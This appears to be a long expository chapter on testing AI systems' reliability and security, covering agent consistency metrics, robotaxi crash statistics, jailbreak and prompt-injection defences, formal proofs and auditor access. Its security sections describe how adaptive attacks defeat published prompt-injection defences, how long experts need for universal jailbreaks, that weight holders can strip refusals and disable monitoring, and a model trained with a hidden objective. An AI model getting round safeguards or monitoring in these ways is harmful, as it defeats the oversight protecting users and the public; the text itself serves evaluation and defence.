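An average success rate doesn't show how consistently a system does the same task. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90 per cent chance of success each time it tries any task. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. A steady agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Both average 90 per cent, but the erratic agent can fail on any task, while the steady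 agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure such differences. The Princeton team, which includes Narayanan, borrowed its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. Its main measure of consistency is

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

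where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0 in the long run. The researchers made only five attempts per task, which makes the measure somewhat generous: that last agent would score 0.2 on average, because chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. They also measured whether an agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.

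Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. These changes simulate accidents and ordinary variation, not deliberate attacks.

Predictability concerns whether an agent knows when it is likely to fail. After each task, the agent states its confidence c as a number between 0 and 1, and the researchers compare this with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

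predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that is 90 per cent confident about every task and succeeds on 90 per cent of them scores 0.91. It is well calibrated, because its confidence is right on average, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures. The team therefore also measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Agents using these models worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were excluded because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. A wrong answer key could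 mark an agent's correct answer as wrong, making a confident agent look overconfident.

Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination on the research tasks did not, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke the airline's rules less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

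These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and another AI model judged the rule violations. High accuracy also limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If its average accuracy a is above one half, its consistency score cannot be below (2a − 1)², which is 0.96 at 99 per cent accuracy. Inconsistency therefore has to shrink as models get close to perfect on a set of tasks. It remains a problem on harder work, where agents succeed often enough for people to rely on them but still fail regularly.

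How much reliability matters depends on how the output is used. A programmer who reviews every change can benefit from an agent that is right nine times in ten, but an airline that lets the same agent issue refunds unsupervised will pay for every mistake. Outsiders can test for consistency with only black-box access. For example, a checker could submit the same recording to HireVue's interview software five times and compare the scores.

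### Driverless cars: counting crashes

Outsiders have got furthest in checking the reliability of driverless cars, largely because American companies must report their crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) introduced this requirement in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives a company five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off or a vehicle is towed. The order applies if the driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash, whoever was at fault. Companies must report certain less serious crashes monthly, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. A company that files a late, incomplete or false report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139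 million for a related series of violations.

The order has changed, so report counts from different years aren't directly comparable. Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report every crash, however slight, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain. A drop in reports after that date could be due to the rule change.

Companies don't have to report how many miles they drive, so the order provides the number of incidents but not the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Using mileage from another source can be misleading if it doesn't cover the same driving as the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, but the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. The paper advises caution in comparing that rate with human crash rates.

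Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which allowed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, to compare it with human drivers. For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers took all companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was not engaged. Since human crash records come mostly from police reports, they then assessed each of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police.

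Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places and years would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's rate per mile was 68 per cent lower. Allowing for chance in Waymo's 64 crashes, the 95 per cent interval for this reduction is roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or the other companies because they had not published their driverless miles.

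Companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which limits what outsiders can learn from them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify 2,450 crashes from these descriptions. Among crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model classed 46 per cent as unreportable because the descriptions didn't mention the police. A count based on the descriptions may therefore be too low.

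Jang also made a comparison that doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 23. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This supports the view that driverless cars are good at avoiding what is in front of them, though it can't be used to work out how often they crash.

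### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided that the company publishes. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count, because the human figures are based on billions of miles.

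| Outcome of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it depends on only three crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo advertises its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". The table supports a factor of about 19 for serious injuries, with an interval from about 7 to more than 90, but only 5 or 6 for injuries of any kind. IIHS's figure for all police-reportable crashes implies a factor of 3. Anyone claiming "10 times safer" therefore needs to state which crashes they mean.

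All these rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Dividing Waymo's crashed vehicles by its miles and comparing the result with 1.9 would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

Some failures don't appear in any of these figures. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything has not crashed, so the federal order doesn't require a report. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. To know how often robotaxis obstruct emergency services, a city would have to define that as a failure and count it separately.

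### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Human drivers in America have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower, which is more than Waymo has driven to date.

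A fleet that has some fatal crashes must drive far more miles than one that has none to show that it is safer than human drivers. If its true rate is half the human one, it can expect 6 fatal crashes in 1.2 billion miles, where human drivers would have 12. With 6 crashes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the expected number is 11.8, just below 12, so 1.2 billion miles is barely enough. If the fleet happened to have more than 6 crashes in that distance, it would have to drive further.

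Simulation can provide evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the study itself, and replaying past crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

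Exposing a bad system takes much less driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. An independent laboratory could therefore keep the worst systems off public roads, even if it could not show that a good one rarely kills people.

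### Safer than whom?

In January 2026 the journalist David Zipper disputed the growing confidence in robotaxis in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The magazine The Argument replied with *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. According to Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes*, one of Zipper's points was that much of the evidence came from Waymo. IIHS's study has since weakened that objection, although IIHS also had to get its mileage data from Waymo.

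A more lasting disagreement is over which human drivers to compare against. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety technology. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober driver in a new car would want a different baseline. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober or attentive people drive.

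Insurance data address part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

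If sober, careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 64 per cent. They would need to have 82 per cent fewer such crashes than the average to match Waymo.

Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes also includes an upward correction, because an estimated 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. The correction is reasonable. Without it, the expected number of crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, but the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

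Empty robotaxis also complicate injury comparisons, because a car with nobody in it has no occupants to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved empty cars. Among the crashes Jang compared, 66 per cent of those with human drivers caused an injury, against 28 per cent of the driverless ones. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. These percentages measure how often a crash causes an injury, not how often crashes happen. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. This is good reason to think that empty cars explain only a small part of the overall reduction in injury crashes.

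On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also can't be extended to other companies, whose cars run different software.

### When an estimate expires

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover several years of software and hardware, and the company pools them because smaller samples would give wider intervals. A new release starts with no miles of its own. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a release would need to drive 3/0.21, or about 14 million miles, without such a crash to show that it was better than human drivers. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so its whole fleet could cover that distance in about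 four weeks. To show with a clean record that the release was at least as good as the pooled average, the fleet would need another 271 million miles. That would take well over a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

Waymo tests each release against its own safety criteria before putting it on the road, and the crash record later provides a check on that process. Outsiders who use the crash record of earlier releases to judge a new one are therefore trusting the company's tests. That trust is more reasonable after many releases with good results, but one faulty update could still cause harm before it showed up in the average crash rate.

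A system's failure rate can change when its mix of cases changes, even if the software stays the same. Suppose medical software makes serious errors in 0.1 per cent of routine cases and 2 per cent of complicated ones. If 5 per cent of a hospital's cases are complicated, the overall rate is 0.195 per cent. If the hospital opens a specialist ward and that share rises to 20 per cent, the overall rate becomes 0.48 per cent, about two and a half times as high. If the vendor publishes separate rates for routine and complicated cases, the hospital can recalculate the overall rate itself.

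Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests of agents over time, because companies move databases, change data formats and update the tools that agents use. A checker can save effort by running the old and new versions of a system on the same tasks and examining only the results that differ. This can reveal that an update made the system worse, but the checker needs to replace the tasks as the system's work changes.

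To say which version of a system an estimate applies to, an outsider has to know which version produced each failure. The federal crash form has a field for the version of the driving system, but this is one of three items that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. If NHTSA agrees, outsiders can count the crashes but can't tell which version was in use in each one.

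## Security: testing against someone who wants to break the system

A system that rarely fails in ordinary use can still be insecure, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes it fail and then repeats it. Checkers therefore test security separately, by trying to break the system or proving that certain attacks cannot succeed.

### What a security claim must specify

A claim that a system is "secure" can be tested only if it specifies what the system protects and against whom. It must identify the asset, such as a score, a model's weights or an applicant's recordings, and the rule that the attacker must not be able to break. It must also describe the attacker's access, skill, time and budget. Security researchers call this specification a threat model.

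*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences for language models, specifies a deliberately weak attacker in its threat model. The attacker can only send text to the model and read the replies, does not know which defence is in place, and uses attacks that are already public. A defence that fails this test needs no harder one, but passing doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who studies it.

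A vendor of interview software might claim:

> This claim covers version 4.2 with default settings. The attacker is an applicant with no special training who can take 50 practice interviews and see the score after each one, but cannot see the code. The attacker may spend 40 hours and $500. Rewording an answer without improving its substance must not raise its score by more than five points out of 100.

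An independent laboratory could hire people to play this applicant. These tests would not cover an employee who edits scores in the vendor's database or a thief who copies the recordings, so the vendor would need separate claims about those threats.

### Behaviour, theft and ordinary bugs

Some attacks try to change how a model behaves. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do something its developer forbids, such as give instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in material that the model reads, such as an e-mail, to make the model act against its user. An outside checker can test for both with black-box access.

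Other attackers want to steal the model's weights, its training data or its users' records. To judge how well a developer protects these, a checker usually has to examine its networks, its logs and the permissions of its staff. Theft of the weights also undermines claims about the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, warns that anyone who holds a model's weights can, with few resources, remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. A claim that a hosted model refuses dangerous requests therefore depends on nobody having copied the weights.

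The software around the model can also have flaws. A bug in the code that reads uploaded recordings might let an attacker take over the vendor's server, even if the model behaves well. Engineers have decades of experience finding such bugs, and they can now prove that software is free of some kinds.

### The attack success rate

For attacks on behaviour, the usual measure is

attack success rate = successful attempts / all attempts by the specified attacker

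A low attack success rate is much less reassuring than a low failure rate, because attackers can try many times. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 500. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and can reuse or sell whatever works. A checker can instead count a task as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. This usually gives a much higher rate, so the checker has to state which method was used when publishing a figure.

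Checkers often use another AI model to decide which attacks succeeded, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks can fool this judge too. They verified all their own successes by hand. A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how useful the system still is.

If 300 attempted attacks all fail, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 1 per cent, but only for attempts drawn in the same way as those 300. An attacker doesn't draw attempts at random, so the limit applies only to the kinds of attack the checker tried.

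### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack comes from an existing collection and stays the same whatever the defence. An adaptive attacker watches how the defended system responds, revises the attack and tries again. People who invent defences have mostly tested them against fixed attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defences give the model extra instructions, some train it on known attacks, and others put a separate detector in front of it. For each defence, the team chose the automated methods it thought most likely to work and gave them plenty of computing power. It also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near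 zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automates this kind of comparison for AI agents. The table gives some results from both studies.

| Defence | Tested by | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Nasr and colleagues | as low as 1% | over 95% |
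| MetaSecAlign | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, protecting GPT-4o-mini | *AutoDojo* | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| PIGuard, protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash | *AutoDojo* | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI, protecting GPT-4o-mini | *AutoDojo* | 7.2% | 15.4% |

Different checkers can get very different results for the same defence. Nasr and colleagues broke PIGuard 71 per cent of the time and ProtectAI's detector more than 90 per cent of the time. Their attacker could see the detectors' confidence scores and their tasks were different, so the studies don't contradict each other. An attack success rate describes one attacker against one system, so quoting it for the defence alone is misleading. A defence called MELON is the clearest example of how the attacker's knowledge affects the result. Nasr and colleagues broke it 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of its design and 95 per cent of the time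 with full knowledge.

Other studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the difference varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful attack of each kind against each defence. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, it rose by only 11.5 percentage points. In a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half of the time against each of the eight defences tested.

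Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones. In a few cases, mainly against weak defences, *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks did worse. A checker should therefore try several kinds of attack, including attacks by people, and report the highest success rate. In Nasr and colleagues' study, human contestants collectively broke every task in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 per cent. The comparison was unequal because it set hundreds of people against one program, but a popular product faces at least that many attackers.

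*AutoDojo* found that defences which suppressed the fixed attack often also made the agent substantially worse at its ordinary work. A buyer who saw only the fixed attack's low success rates might pay for a less useful product and get little security in return.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They accept that detectors are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. For a developer whose system will always be breakable, the effort an attack takes may be the more useful measure.

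### How much effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests. By late 2025 it had found one for every system whose safeguards it had tested, but the effort required had grown. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Doing the same with another leading system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

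That is roughly a fortyfold increase, but it comes from two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team (the staff who play the attackers) gave two figures for a single model: about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A developer could truthfully advertise the five-hour figure even if most of its rules were easy to break.

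More capable models are not automatically harder to attack. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

More recent results show the same unevenness. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no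 universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

An outsider can compare such a sum with an attacker's budget. A bored teenager is unlikely to spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, but for a criminal gang or an intelligence service it is a small expense. The figure also depends on the skill of FAR.AI's attackers, and somebody with a better idea might do it for $50. Counting hours of expert work has the same weakness, and the hours also vary with luck and with which experts do the testing.

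These estimates can go out of date within weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it. Anthropic suspended access for everybody. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the cause was a cybersecurity-related jailbreak, and that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. FAR.AI's favourable result came out a month later. Both findings may well be right for the system at the time.

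Government testing depends on the companies' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports from September that the institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models.

### Guarantees for small changes

For some narrow rules, a checker can replace attempts to break the system with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing provides one for classifiers, such as software that recognises objects in photographs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version of this guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

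Suppose that at least a share p_A of noisy copies would get the top answer, and at most a share p_B would get any one other answer. Then no change to the input smaller than R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Since 90 per cent of the curve lies below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then

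R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula follows from how far an attacker can shift the vote. Changing the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. At worst, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. In the example, a change of 0.64 could move both to zero, a tie at 50 per cent each, so the original answer still wins after any smaller change.

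The checker estimates p_A and p_B from a sample, as for a failure rate. A sample can support a guarantee against every attacker here because the system draws the noise and the attacker cannot influence it. To allow for sampling error, the checker has to use a low estimate of p_A and a high estimate of p_B.

However, the guarantee covers very little. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly, a distance of 0.64 allows each number to change by about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. An attacker who moves the object or changes the lighting far exceeds that distance. The guarantee also doesn't show that the original answer was right.

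Attacks on language models are even less limited to small changes, because a user can replace nearly every word of a forbidden request and still ask for the same thing. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it would also make the system worse at recognising any input.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification can cover a much wider range of inputs than testing, but so far mainly for conventional software. Someone states the desired property of the program mathematically and writes a proof that it holds for every permitted input. A separate program then checks each step of the proof.

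Until recently this took years of expert work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the AI model Claude wrote such proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

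The proofs cover 239 entry points, small test programs that engineers normally use to feed a library random data. Each program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not have established this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Outsiders can run the proof checker themselves, so they don't have to trust Claude's or Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, among other materials, and has invited others to verify the work. Outsiders still have to judge whether the proved statement is the one they care about.

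"Exits normally" is a modest requirement, since a library could meet it and still return the wrong result every time. The proofs do not cover other ways of using the same libraries, or programs that do several things at once. They apply to code for RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof is for the patched code, so a company still running the old version isn't protected.

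Work on x86 has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about one complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about the compiled program, so a faulty compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions) cannot invalidate it.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that a formal proof about a program running on Linux still relies on descriptions of the processor and the operating system, on the proof checker, and on the statement of the property. A mistake in any of them can make the proof worthless. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property proved about it. Even the best-known verified systems, which experts had reviewed for years, turned out to have bugs.

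Stating the property correctly is harder than it sounds. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a collection of programming problems with formal statements of what each program should do, and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 entries. CLEVER's creators had accepted all of these entries. The error rate may differ for other specifications, and "does not crash" is easier to state than most requirements. An AI system can now produce proofs faster than people can read the statements being proved, so checkers' time is probably best spent on the statements.

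Nobody can prove that a language model will refuse to help build a weapon, because there is no mathematical definition of a dangerous answer. Proofs can protect the software that stores the weights and handles users' files, but claims about the model's behaviour still depend on people trying to break the model.

### Inviting people to attack

Developers can get more people to look for flaws by making it safe and worthwhile to report them. Under a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company tells outsiders where to send a report and how the company will handle it. The finder usually keeps the flaw secret until the company has had time to fix it. The Star reports that the UK institute similarly shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

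A bug bounty pays only for successful attacks, so participants have a strong reason to adapt, which a contractor paid by the hour may not. If a company publicly offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and gets no valid claim for a year, that is some evidence that the people who could find one would want more than $20,000 for the work. The evidence is weak if few people knew of the offer or if criminals were paying more. Companies decide which flaws qualify, and a bounty that covers only biological weapons would leave the 10-minute jailbreaks for other subjects unreported. They may also require participants to keep their findings secret to get paid.

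Outsiders who test a product without an invitation take a legal risk. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and laws against hacking can apply. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise to do neither.

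Such a promise needs to cover more than security in the narrow sense. A researcher who uses invented applicants to test whether interview software mishears deaf speakers might break the vendor's terms in the same way as an attacker, but would not obviously be looking for a "security flaw". A useful policy would state which tests it allows, what the researcher must do with any personal data, and how long the researcher must wait before publishing.

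### Certificates that expire

Most buyers of AI software can't run a contest with 500 attackers, so they look for a certificate. Many already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over things like server access. But even a good report doesn't show whether an attacker can trick the company's AI agent into leaking a customer's file.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the company AIUC, addresses such behaviour. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes its use at Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors. Certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination. Desai's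 firm sells such assessments. The SOC 2 criteria are also changing, and KPMG expects the new version to cover AI.

The combination makes sense, because an attacker will use whichever way in is easier. Quarterly tests also suit AI better than yearly ones, but if a vendor updates its agent every week, about 12 of every 13 versions will go into use untested. Thousands of scenarios drawn from past incidents are fixed attacks unless the testers adapt them to each agent. Buyers should ask whether the testers did so, given that the results for MetaSecAlign went from 2 to 96 per cent. The certificate would be more informative if it stated the attacker's access and budget, and the highest success rate the testers achieved. AIUC also accredits the auditors who apply its standard, so buyers have to rely on one company for both the test and the testers.

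### Publishing flaws

Nasr and colleagues published their methods as well as their results, though they recognised that attackers could use them. They argued that secrecy would be more dangerous, because developers would keep relying on defences that only looked strong. Their results support this, since the defences had good published figures and a company choosing among them would have had no reason to doubt them.

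The UK institute's 10-minute jailbreak is evidence for both sides. The expert could work that fast because the weakness was already public, so publication had made an attack easier. But the developer could have read about the weakness too, and it released the system without fixing it.

The harm from publishing an attack depends largely on whether anyone can fix the flaw. The developer of a hosted model can fix it for all users at once, which leaves the published attack with little use. But a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so instructions for attacking it stay useful as long as people run the model. This is a good reason to withhold the method even after the usual waiting period when the possible harm is severe.

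A checker can withhold the attack method and still publish the system's name and version, the rule that was broken, the attacker's access and the hours or dollars spent. Yet the UK institute did not name the two systems in its comparison, and The New York Times, whose article The Star carried, agreed not to name a chatbot that had given the red team a recipe for a lethal mixture. Naming a system may draw attackers to it before the developer has fixed it. After the fix, anonymity mainly protects the developer, because customers can't avoid a product they can't identify. FAR.AI named all four models it tested, including the two it broke for under $300.

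## Outside checkers: access, resources and independence

Attackers who knew how the MELON defence worked broke it more often than those who did not. Similarly, what outside checkers can establish depends partly on how much the developer shows them. It also depends on how many tests they can afford and whether they would lose their next contract over a bad result.

### What each kind of access can reveal

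Black-box and white-box access are points on a longer scale. For each kind of access, the table gives one question about interview software that such access would help a checker answer.

| Access to | Question |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the software garble deaf speakers' answers more often than hearing speakers' answers? |
| Output probabilities | How close did a rejected answer come to passing? |
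| Internal activations | Does the model pick up an applicant's likely age from the voice? |
| Weights | How easily could someone with a copy of the model retrain it to ignore its safeguards? |
| Training data | How many deaf speakers did the developer include? |
| Documents, logs and staff | Did the developer know about the errors before it sold the software? |

A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and it gives every possible next piece a probability before choosing one. Most users see only the chosen text. Suppose a particular forbidden answer is ten pieces long and each piece has a probability of one half, given the pieces before it. The model will produce that answer about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). A checker who sees only outputs would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A checker who can see the probabilities can calculate the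 answer's likelihood by multiplying ten numbers, but only for an exact wording the checker has already thought of.

To find out whether a model picks up applicants' ages, a checker can train a small program called a probe to predict age from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new applicants, the information is present in the model, although the model may not use it to score anyone. A checker who has the weights can also retrain the model, or calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most. That calculation makes the search for attacks much faster.

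Even full access to the model can't show what the developer knew. Finding that out requires reading the bug reports and e-mails or talking to the engineers. Checkers also can't learn from the weights how often employers overrule the software's scores, because only the deployers have those records.

### The argument against black-box audits

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. A checker who works by trial and error can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and will probably miss unusual failures. A finished product's outputs also depend on both the model and its filters, so the checker may not know which of them blocked a dangerous answer, which matters if someone could later remove the filters. With the weights, a checker can search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't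 normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted "outside-the-box" access to things such as code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Developers worry that such access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that checkers can test a model without taking a copy away, either by running their tests on the developer's servers or by working in a secure room under contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar safeguards for documents. A developer could show the most sensitive ones to a few members of the audit team on its premises, or have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share.

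Cen and Alur argued, also in 2024, that a meaningful audit needs at least black-box access. This is compatible with the previous argument, since a minimum can be insufficient. Neither argument established how much each further kind of access would help. In an early experiment in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, though, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

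### Varying access, data and compute together

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access more systematically. They argue that the debate about access has neglected auditors' need for data and computing power. If more data and computing power can make up for limited access, auditors may be able to do useful work even when a company refuses to open up its model.

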